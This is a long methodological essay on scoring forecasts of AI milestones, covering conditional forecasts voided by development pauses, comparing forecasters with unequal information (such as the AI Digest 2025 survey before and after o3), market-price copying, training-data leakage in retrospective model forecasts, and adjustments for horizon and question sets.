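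On a literal reading, these pauses void the forecast, because OpenAI could have kept training and chose not to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is hard to reconcile with going as fast as technically feasible. The first pause had probably begun before the forecast was published, so the condition may already have been false by then.

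The first argument against voiding is that the two pauses were short, lasting about three weeks in total, or roughly 2% of the time between the forecast and the end of 2028. They also affected only one company, while others kept going. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models there whose training runs had finished between July and October. METR also found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't show that the pauses had no effect, since progress might have been even faster without them. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted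 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The forecasters did not treat the August forecast as void. In November they compared it with METR's findings, from which they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. If their estimate is right, his forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92. The pauses can't explain this error, because a slowdown would have made the speed-up smaller. On 1 December Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was still urging a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so he evidently did not think one had taken place.

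The case for keeping the forecast is stronger. If a three-week stop at one company were enough to void it, the condition would almost never hold and the forecast could never be scored. A long, industry-wide stop could justify voiding it, but that would bring back the problem of shared causes. OpenAI stopped partly because its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, so rapid progress makes pauses more likely. Suppose that in 50 of 100 futures a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029 if nobody stopped, and that companies stop for a year in 30 of those but in only 5 of the others. Voiding the 35 futures with a stop leaves 65, and the milestone arrives in 20 of them, or 31%. A forecaster who had correctly said "50% if nobody stops" would look overconfident. The August forecasts rely heavily on a model of technical progress, so they are probably causal claims like this one.

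If a slowdown occurs, counting the forecast when the milestone arrives but voiding it when the milestone doesn't arrive rewards exaggeration. If slowdowns happen half the time regardless of the milestone, a forecaster who believes the milestone has a 50% chance would do best by reporting 67%, because the analyst would discard half of the misses and none of the hits.

Forecasters have kept changing the condition. In November, Lifland and his co-authors assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves open how much is substantial. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions", a condition that even a short pause might breach. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes that "these timelines become longer" if companies or governments limit the pace, but doesn't say by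 how much.

A clause like this one would have settled the matter in August: "This forecast is void if, before the milestone arrives or the deadline passes, the developer of the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index stops training its most capable models for more than 90 days in total, because of law, safety concerns or an agreement with other developers. Delays to single runs don't count. A named arbiter will decide from public statements." The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's three weeks would not have voided the forecast, whichever company was in the lead.

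The authors would also have needed to give a probability for the condition. They deliberately left this out because they thought a forecast without slowdowns was more informative. If Kokotajlo had given the condition a 70% probability, an analyst reading his 50% as a conditional probability could have put his unconditional probability between 35% and 65%. To narrow that range, Kokotajlo would have had to say what he expected if a long stop happened.

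## Comparing forecasts made with different information

Two people can give different probabilities for the same milestone because one knows something the other doesn't. Their scores will show whose forecast was closer to the outcome, but not who made better use of what they knew. An analyst comparing forecasters has to decide which to measure.

### What extra information is worth

Consider again Ruth's 100 equally likely futures. There is an investment boom in 45 of them, and 30 of those have an AI bestseller. The other 55 have neither. A forecaster who can't tell whether a boom is under way should say 30%, and expects a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An informed forecaster should say 67% in a boom and 0% otherwise, and expects

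0.45 × 0.67 × 0.33 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.10.

The gain of 0.11 is the variance of the informed forecasts, which measures how far they move from 30%, so information that never changes the forecast produces no gain.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved a result that holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. If one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both use their knowledge correctly, the first has the better expected score unless the extra knowledge leaves the forecast unchanged. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) treats forecasts made at different times as an important case of this. A later forecaster can know everything public that an earlier one knew, plus whatever has happened since, so the later forecast should score better on average even if the two forecasters are equally skilled.

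The informed forecaster won't always get the better score. In 15 of Ruth's futures there is a boom but no bestseller, and in those the informed forecaster scores 0.44, which is worse than the uninformed forecaster's 0.09.

If the informed forecaster overreacts and says 100% whenever there is a boom, her expected score is 0.15. This is still better than his 0.21, so her forecasts are closer on average. But he made better use of his information, because he could not have done better than 0.21, while she could have scored 0.10. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about the logarithmic score, where each information set has its own best achievable score. In this example, the best achievable score is 0.61 without knowledge of the boom and 0.29 with it.

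For real AI milestones nobody knows these limits, so analysts must approximate them. The theorem also doesn't determine who ranks higher when each person knows something the other doesn't, as when a chip engineer and a publisher both forecast the bestseller. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), the ranking may then depend on the scoring rule.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

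AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher on two of the survey's benchmarks.

The research institute Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

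| Measure | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
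| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and revenue is the latest monthly figure multiplied by twelve.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined two very different sets of answers. Epoch AI says that the median before o3 was around 30% below the outcome and the median after it around 10% above. These figures must be percentage points, because Binksmith and his co-authors report that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier group's median. The two medians were therefore about 11% and 51%. If the survey had closed on 19 December, its respondents would have looked far too pessimistic, and if it had opened on 21 December, somewhat too optimistic.

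The later group's error was about a third of the earlier group's. That is what the theorem predicts, even though the later group seems to have overreacted to the news. The smaller error is not evidence that the later group understood AI better, since they had seen a model score more than twice what the earlier group expected a year later.

### Scoring the answers before and after o3

To score the two groups separately, an analyst would first sort the answers by time. The reference figures on the form don't reliably show what respondents knew, because the organisers updated them several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some respondents who predicted slower progress on SWE-bench Verified had reasoned from the old figure of 55%. Anyone who answered between the announcement and the update may or may not have heard the news. It is safest to leave those answers out of the main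 comparison and check whether adding them to either group changes the result.

The analyst would then score both groups against the same outcomes and rank people only within their own group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives such ranks for some of the project's staff, out of 138 people who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before o3. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th among those who answered after it. Kokotajlo came 31 places behind Vollmer overall, but both were in the top 6% of people with similar information.

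These ranks also show how much the news helped. If Kokotajlo was 41st overall and 8th in the earlier group, then 33 of the top 41 had answered after o3. The later group made up two-thirds of the field, so its proportional share would have been about 27. Answering late was an advantage, but it wasn't decisive. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and she registered her answers on 13 December, before o3 was announced, according to her review on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so news that made most people more optimistic might not have improved her other answers.

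Different people answered before and after o3, which still complicates the comparison. Those who waited until January may have been more careful, or less interested. The analyst can check for this by comparing the two groups on a question that o3 had little bearing on, such as the survey's question about what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. If the later group did better on that question too, its lead on FrontierMath may be partly due to who was in the group.

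### Matching forecasts by date

The survey's organisers had a time for every answer. When forecasts come from different places, the analyst has to match them:

1. Find the day on which each forecaster gave the forecast. A published survey can be months older than the paper that reports it.
2. Pair it with the other side's most recent forecast on or before that day, never a later one.
3. Look for important news between the two dates. If there was any, drop the pair or report it separately.
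4. Compare average scores over the remaining pairs only.

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows why the second step matters. Its latest estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, nearly the same as the AI Digest survey's 40%. But Metaculus users can revise their forecasts until a question closes, while the survey stopped taking answers in January. A fair comparison would match each person's survey answer with the Metaculus estimate from the same day.

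An analyst who matches forecasts by date must also decide what to do with old ones. Suppose Ruth gave 30% in an interview in March and hasn't mentioned the subject since. Comparing her 30% with a market price from September penalizes her for six months of news that she had no chance to respond to. The same comparison is fairer if she made the forecast on a forecasting platform, because she could have changed her number there.

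Matching reduces the sample size. If few pairs remain, the analyst may have to accept a gap of a few weeks between forecasts or use a baseline instead.

### A baseline from the data of the day

A baseline makes it possible to compare forecasts that have no partner from the same date. The analyst collects only data that people could have seen on the day of the forecast, and applies a fixed rule to it, such as "the best score will stay where it is". The forecast gets credit for the part of the baseline's error that it removes:

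credit = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

For FrontierMath forecasts made before o3, the "no change" baseline was 2%, which missed the outcome by 38.7 points. The median forecast missed by about 30 points, an error 22% smaller than the baseline's. For forecasts made after o3, the baseline was 24% and missed by 16.7 points, while the median missed by about 10, an error 40% smaller. The later group did better after allowing for its better starting point, but by less than the raw errors suggest. This is one question with one outcome, so the difference could easily be luck.

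The credit depends heavily on which starting figure the analyst uses. Take the median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which missed the outcome by 7.1 points:

| Starting figure | Source | Baseline's error | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | The form when the survey opened | 25.9 points | 73% |
| 62% | Best eligible score in December 2024 | 18.9 points | 62% |
| 71.7% | OpenAI's announcement of o3 | 9.2 points | 23% |

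The organisers did not count the 71.7% because they classed it as the best of five attempts, and the question allowed only one. A respondent who knew this would have started from 62%, while one who had only read the headlines would have started from 71.7%. Similarly, the 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%. If 18.7% is used as the starting figure, the later group earns 55%.

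Sometimes the organisers themselves have old data. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The revenue figure they gave, $4.7 billion, was also out of date, because its OpenAI component dated from August. Epoch AI's retrospective estimate for the end of 2024 is about $6.4 billion. Respondents' median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure they were given. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. Old data could therefore explain roughly two-fifths of the shortfall from $30.4 billion, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

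An analyst building a baseline years later can make the opposite mistake of using data newer than the forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers. AI leaderboards change too, so the analyst should use an archived copy from the day of the forecast where one exists.

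### The last forecast or the whole history

On a forecasting platform people can revise their forecasts, so each question leaves a history. The simplest method scores only the forecast that stood when the question closed. Another averages the score over the life of the question:

average Brier = (1/T) ∫ (p(s) − y)² ds

where T is how long the question was open and p(s) is the forecast standing at time s.

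Suppose a question about the AI bestseller stays open for ten months, and no bestseller appears. The crowd says 50% for six months and then drops to 10%. Ruth says 20% throughout. A latecomer says 15% from the seventh month on.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–10 | Brier at close | Average Brier while forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 50% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.154 |
| Ruth | 20% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
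| Latecomer | none | 15% | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The crowd scores better than Ruth at close, but she scores much better over the full ten months because she doubted the milestone before others did. The latecomer has the best average only because he missed the hard months. Over the four months when both he and the crowd were forecasting, the crowd's average score is better than his by 0.010 to 0.023. The rule is therefore to compare any two forecasters by their average scores over the days when both had a forecast standing.

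Whether Eli Lifland has been a more accurate forecaster than the Metaculus community depends on which score is used. He did slightly worse than the community by score at resolution, but better by score across all times. The comparison came up because Samotsvety, the forecasting group he belongs to, had put the risk of an AI catastrophe about ten times higher than Metaculus users did. When a reader asked which group to believe, another forecaster defended Samotsvety by saying that Lifland alone was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community.

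The defender thought the score over time was the better measure of skill, but conceded that it puts the community at a disadvantage, because few people have forecast when a question is new. An individual can also choose which questions to enter and when, while the community has a forecast on every question that anyone answers. But Lifland had answered a very large number of questions, which makes it hard to keep every forecast up to date and may explain why he was behind at close.

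Timing can affect a score more than the method used to combine forecasts. On Metaculus' logarithmic score for yes-or-no questions, where higher was better, the community scored 0.426 at resolution and 0.261 over all times. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records raised these scores by only 0.012 and 0.019.

Scoring at close is suitable for deciding whose forecast to trust the day before a deadline. For AI milestones, people usually want to know who predicted them early, so the average score over time is more useful. Neither method shows whether Lifland was right about an AI catastrophe, because his record comes from other questions.

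### Unreleased results

Comparing forecasts made on the same date equalises only public information. In early December 2024, some people at OpenAI presumably knew how o3 was doing on FrontierMath, and nobody outside did. Once that knowledge became public, it cut the median error in the survey from about 30 points to 10, which gives a rough idea of how much it helped. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark, and had the problems and solutions for all but 50 of its questions.

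An employee who beat the crowd on 10 December might therefore have known more without being a better forecaster. The analyst could ask respondents where they work, score laboratory staff separately and follow them over time. If their lead disappears when the company publishes its results, it probably came from private knowledge, but a lasting lead may mean that they are better forecasters or that they already know about the next model.

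If the aim is to find the most accurate forecast, excluding staff altogether would be a mistake, because it doesn't matter why someone is right.

### Copying a price

A forecaster who can see a market price can repeat it and get the same score as the market. Paleka and colleagues note that people on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Any person or language model asked the question later could have looked up the market price.

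The best measurements come from ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI models and people on questions about many subjects, not AI in particular. Entrants see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score from submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after allowing for the number of comparisons, though the median of 39 superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi came close.

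ForecastBench reports an index on which answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Almost all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher, at 70.9, if they had simply copied it.

The remedy that Paleka and his co-authors propose is to measure a forecaster's edge over the crowd:

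edge = Brier score of the price − Brier score of the forecaster

A forecaster's edge is the squared error of the market price minus the squared error of the forecast, so a forecaster who copies the price has an edge of zero. If the price is 30%, the forecaster says 20% and the milestone doesn't happen, the edge is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

The analyst should compare a forecast with the price that the forecaster saw. ForecastBench scores entrants against the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. On 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. The difference of 0.0076 is nearly half the margin by which the superforecasters beat the newer price on their own questions.

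Comparing a forecast with the right price still doesn't show whether the forecaster copied that price. As Dominus points out, a forecast can be close to the price however the forecaster arrived at it. If the price is 30%, a researcher who worked out 30% alone and one who looked it up both have an edge of zero. To tell them apart, a survey would have to collect an answer before showing the price and another afterwards.

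The superforecasters' numbers also come from a single round in July 2024, while newer AI systems have kept entering. The company Good Judgment objected to comparing the two groups. Measuring each group against the market on the questions it answered makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but it can't show how well the same superforecasters would forecast now.

### Asking a model about the past

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast as if it were an earlier year, then score its forecasts immediately against known outcomes. This works only if the model doesn't know those outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways later information reaches the model.

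The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to predict, as if it were 2023, whether an AI will win Olympiad gold by 2030. If the researcher uses only questions that have resolved, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be certain until 2030. Paleka and his co-authors found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

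Search engines also leak later information, because they rank old pages by what has since become important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

The model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and responded that it had no information about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question reduces the risk that the model was trained on the answer, and using only events after the model's release nearly eliminates it.

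*AI forecasting in 2026* cites leakage as a reason to distrust papers in which models beat superforecasters on resolved questions. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. With this approach, forecasts of distant AI milestones can't be scored for years.

### Separating bias, information and noise

When forecasters differ in both knowledge and skill, a statistical model can divide their scores into parts. Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that separates bias, information and noise. A simplified version for the Brier score shows the idea. Suppose events happen at rate r, and a forecaster's errors consist of a constant bias and random noise. Then

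expected Brier = r(1 − r) − information + bias² + noise

where information is the variance of the best forecasts she could make from the signals she uses, and noise is the variance of her random errors.

Suppose 40% of events happen. One forecaster answers 40% every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Another can divide the questions into two equal groups, with chances of 20% and 60%, which lowers her expected score by 0.04. But her forecasts are ten points too high on average, which adds 0.01, and her random errors of about 17 points add 0.03, so her expected score is also 0.24. Her forecasts are still more useful to anyone who can correct them. Averaging many of her forecasts for each question would remove the noise, and subtracting ten points would remove the bias, leaving her with 0.20. These corrections wouldn't improve the first forecaster's score, because his forecasts have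 no noise or bias to remove. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) observes that averaging is good at reducing noise but doesn't necessarily reduce bias or add information.

In this model, "information" means the useful signal in someone's forecasts, not what the person had access to. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on the same questions and news, changing only the scoring rule used to reward them. On 965 new questions, the copy trained with the Brier score scored 0.1648 and the one trained with the logarithmic score scored 0.1653. Copies with similar scores had different estimated mixtures of bias, information and noise. Since they all had the same news, any real difference in information came from how they used it. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the main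 comparison included only one copy trained with each rule.

The method therefore can't distinguish a laboratory employee who has seen an unreleased result from an outsider who worked it out from public data, because both would show high information. An analyst who wants to compare the two forecasters' judgment has to know what each had seen. Turtel and colleagues also caution that the parts are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions about how forecasts are distributed.

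The model also needs many resolved questions that don't all depend on the same thing. The AI Digest survey had five benchmarks, and one year of fast AI progress could raise all five. From those results alone, the model could not distinguish people who understood where AI was heading from people who are always optimistic and happened to answer before such a year.

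## Adjusting for horizon and for different sets of questions

An error of two years is small for a forecast that looked ten years ahead and large for one that looked one year ahead. If an analyst averages errors in years across both horizons, the ten-year forecasts largely determine the average, and whoever made more of them tends to score worse. Probability scores also depend on the horizon. Few milestones are likely to arrive within any one year, so a forecaster can score well at that horizon by answering 5% to everything. Over ten years the same milestones may be closer to even chances, and someone who can't tell which of them will arrive can expect a Brier score of about 0.25.

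### Four adjustments to one set of forecasts

Suppose Ruth and Sam each give median forecasts of how long AI will take to produce a hit song, a feature film, a video game and a mathematical proof. They make some forecasts ten years before the milestone arrives and others one year before. The baseline is a trend line drawn on the day of each forecast. All figures are in years.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error | Baseline's error |
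|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Ruth | 13 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Song | Sam | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Film | Ruth | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Film | Sam | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Game | Ruth | 14 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Game | Sam | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Proof | Ruth | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Proof | Sam | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Sam has the smaller average error, but Ruth does better under all four adjustments.

| Method | Ruth | Sam |
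|---|---|---|
| Raw average error | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Separate averages, long and short | 3.0 and 0.2 years | 5.0 and 0.5 years |
| Typical ratio of predicted to actual wait | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 50% | 31% |
| Regression | 1.1 years better than Sam | |

The simplest adjustment is to average the errors separately at each horizon h:

E(h) = (1/n) Σ |m − w|

where m is the predicted wait, w is the actual wait and n is the number of forecasts at that horizon. Ruth is more accurate at both horizons. She lost on the raw average only because three of her four forecasts were long. Separate averages need few assumptions, but they split the data into small groups: Ruth's short-range average rests on one forecast, and so does Sam's long-range average. A forecaster can still look good by picking the easiest milestones at each horizon, and an analyst can move the boundary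 between "short" and "long" until a favourite wins.

With real data, the analyst should sort forecasts by the predicted wait or by the deadline in the question, because both are known on the day of the forecast. Sorting by the actual wait fills the short-wait group with milestones that arrived sooner than people expected. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call this a "surprisingly-early bias" and note that even perfectly calibrated forecasts would look wrong in that group.

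Another option is to treat errors as ratios. The analyst averages

|ln(m / w)|

and converts the result back into a ratio. Ruth's dates are typically off by a factor of 1.29. This measure rewards proportional accuracy, so predicting twelve years when the answer is ten counts the same as predicting 1.2 years when the answer is one. The logarithm matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will take either 5 or 20 years, with equal chances. If the analyst uses the percentage error, |m − w| / w, naming 5 years gives an expected error of 38% and naming 20 gives 150%, because a date that is too early can never be wrong by more than 100%. With the logarithm, both answers have the same expected error. Ratios mislead when errors don't grow in step with the wait. Someone who predicts one week for an event that takes two gets the same penalty as someone who predicts ten years for one that takes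 twenty, so a forecaster can gain by avoiding very short waits. The method also leaves out milestones that have not arrived.

An analyst can instead apply the earlier credit formula at each horizon:

improvement(h) = 1 − (forecaster's average error at h / baseline's average error at h)

Ruth removes 40% of the baseline's error at the long horizon and 60% at the short one. Sam removes 17% and 44%. The table gives the average of the two horizons. Scoring improvement over the baseline rewards people for adding something to the trend, and it stops them from gaining by choosing an easy horizon. But they can still gain by choosing milestones for which the trend line is obviously wrong. The result is also unstable when the baseline is nearly right. If the trend line had missed the proof by 0.1 years instead of 0.5, the same forecasts from Ruth would give her a short-range improvement of −100% and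 an average of −30%, while Sam's average would be 26%.

A regression estimates everything together:

error = forecaster effect + question effect + b × (1 if long, 0 if short) + noise

With two forecasts per question, subtracting Sam's error from Ruth's removes the question effect. For the song and the proof, which Ruth and Sam forecast at the same horizon, the differences are −2.0 and −0.2, so Ruth's error is 1.1 years smaller on average. For the film and the game, where only Ruth's forecast was long, the differences average +2.45. The long horizon therefore adds 2.45 + 1.1 = 3.55 years to the error. The film and the game don't affect the comparison of Ruth with Sam, because the regression uses them only to estimate b.

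The regression rewards forecasters who are more accurate than others on the same question, after allowing for horizon. It assumes that Ruth's advantage is the same number of years at every horizon, but her advantage was two years for the song and about ten weeks for the proof. A regression on the logarithm of the error instead estimates that her errors are 45% smaller than Sam's, which describes both cases better. A specialist can also gain by answering only questions in her own field, because the regression gives each person a single level of skill across all subjects.

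With so few forecasts, separate averages are the best thing to publish. A regression becomes worthwhile when many people have forecast the same milestones at several horizons.

### Are distant forecasts less accurate?

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, compared Brier scores with the time left until a question resolved. The data were about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where anyone could post and judge a prediction, and about 48,000 readings of the Metaculus community forecast. A later check used 228,872 individual Metaculus forecasts.

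Comparing different questions gave a different result from comparing early and late forecasts on the same question. A positive correlation below means that a longer time goes with a worse score.

| | PredictionBook | Metaculus, first data | Metaculus, fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between questions | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Within a question | Earlier forecasts worse | Earlier forecasts worse | Earlier forecasts worse (+0.19 on average) |

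Only PredictionBook showed opposite patterns between and within questions. Long questions there got slightly better scores than short ones, but within a question, people did better as the answer approached. On Metaculus, there was no clear relation between a question's length and its score, since chance alone could easily produce correlations as small as those in the table.

Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the distant future. For example, a one-month question might ask which laboratory will lead a leaderboard, and a five-year question might ask whether AI will have replaced every human job. Suppose the crowd's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16 over the month on the first question, and from 0.04 to 0.01 over the five years on the second. Later forecasts are better on both questions, but the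 five-year question has far better scores because its answer was fairly obvious from the start. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The PredictionBook effect between questions is also tiny. In niplav's linear fit, a question that takes a year longer to resolve has a Brier score about 0.008 lower. The effect within questions is larger, but a straight line exaggerates it, since it would put the Brier score above 1 for forecasts made little more than a year before resolution. Half of the forecasts were made less than about four months before resolution, and fewer than a quarter were made more than a year before, so these results don't show how accurate ten-year AI forecasts are.

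For horizon adjustments, comparisons within questions are more relevant than comparisons across questions, because they keep the question fixed. They still mix the effects of horizon and information, since a later forecaster has also seen more news.

The few figures for AI questions alone mix differences in horizon with differences in the set of questions. In one published breakdown of Metaculus' record, the community's average Brier score on AI questions was 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. Those averages cover 46, 21 and 13 questions respectively, because most of the questions had not been open for a year. The community may have been worse at longer horizons, or the 13 questions that were open that long may have been harder.

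### Milestones that can only surprise early

Rethink Priorities followed up on niplav's study and found that people on both sites overestimated the chance of a "yes", apparently by more when the question was further from resolving. Hoga and Lehmann offer an explanation based on when forecasters get their scores.

People can check a time-fixed event only on a scheduled date, whereas a time-varying event can happen at any time. Whether a party controls the Senate after an election is time-fixed. Whether an AI will write a bestseller before 2029 is time-varying, because a "yes" can come any day but a "no" can come only at the end of 2028. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore cares more about the score she would get for a "yes" than the score she would get for a "no".

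Suppose she gives a milestone a 30% chance, made up of 20% for arriving early and 10% for arriving late. If an early score is worth 1.5 times as much to her as a late one, her best report under the Brier score is

(0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 36%.

If she cares equally about early and late scores, 0.5 becomes 0 and she reports 30%. Hoga and Lehmann prove that the CRPS has the same flaw when forecasters are scored on arrival, because an impatient forecaster does best by moving her whole arrival distribution earlier.

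To look for this in practice, they sorted the 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in August 2024 by hand. They classed 775 as time-fixed and 798 as questions about events that could happen early but that nobody could rule out early. For each of 202 active forecasters, they then compared forecasts on the two kinds of question, weighting the forecasts so that both kinds covered similar topics.

Among events that forecasters put at 25%, 23.2% of the time-fixed ones happened but only 17.1% of the time-varying ones. For time-varying events with a 70% chance of happening, the average forecast was 79%. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on time-varying events and 0.0023 on time-fixed ones. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the difference would have improved accuracy on time-varying events by more than 3.5%.

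The evidence for the overestimate is stronger than the evidence that impatience causes it, because people who expect the world to change faster than it does would make the same errors. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen, as they would be if forecasters were impatient. This is evidence against a habit of saying "yes", but people who overestimate change would also give low answers to such questions.

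AI made up only 3% of the time-varying forecasts, and the median forecast horizon was 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to be larger at longer horizons but could not measure it. For now, the safest course is to compare groups on the same mixture of time-fixed and time-varying questions. Organisers can also avoid the incentive by scoring everyone on one fixed date, even if the milestone comes early. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this remedy.

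### A 50% question and a 5% question

Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable even at the same horizon. Say Ruth answers 100 questions of which half come true, and Sam answers 100 of which 5% do. Ruth can divide hers into two equal groups, one with a 30% chance and one with a 70% chance. Sam knows nothing except the base rate, which is the share of such events that happen, so he says 5% every time. Their expected scores are

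Ruth: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

Sam: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would score 0.25 on Ruth's questions and 0.0475 on Sam's. Ruth improves on that baseline by 16% and Sam doesn't improve on it, even though his score is less than a quarter of hers.

Skill is also harder to see in a raw score when events are rare. Tess answers Sam's questions and can tell that ten of them have a 32% chance and the other ninety have a 2% chance. Her expected score is 0.039, which is 17% better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Ruth's percentage improvement is about the same, but her score improves by 0.04 points and Tess's by only 0.008. An average over both sets would therefore mostly measure performance on the 50% questions. Paleka and colleagues also warn that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with high base rates.

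Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping the uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a chance between p and 1 − p, even if she knows the chance exactly. With an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should skip everything between 20% and 80%, a range that includes many of the most interesting AI milestones.

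A forecaster's score can depend far more on the questions than on the forecaster. In tests of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to differences between questions and 0.5% to differences between models. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share well, but the questions' share stayed between 83% and 90% whichever model the researchers left out.

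### When people skip questions

The next table gives Brier scores for Ruth, Sam and Tess, who each skipped one of four new questions. Questions A and B turned out to be hard, while C and D were easy.

| | A | B | C | D | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.20 | 0.26 | none | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| Sam | 0.30 | none | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.130 |
| Tess | none | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.140 |
| Question average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | |

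Sam has the best raw average because he skipped B. If the analyst subtracts each question's average score from every score on that question, Ruth averages −0.033, Tess +0.013 and Sam +0.020, so the order reverses. This adjustment assumes that the people answering one question are about as good as those answering another. If only experts answered A, its average would be low, and a good forecaster would look ordinary on it.

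Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) also divide by the standard deviation of the scores on each question in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*. This prevents a few questions with widely spread scores from determining the ranking, but it magnifies small differences on questions where forecasters nearly agree. A gap of 0.01 on D would then count as much as a gap of about 0.07 on A.

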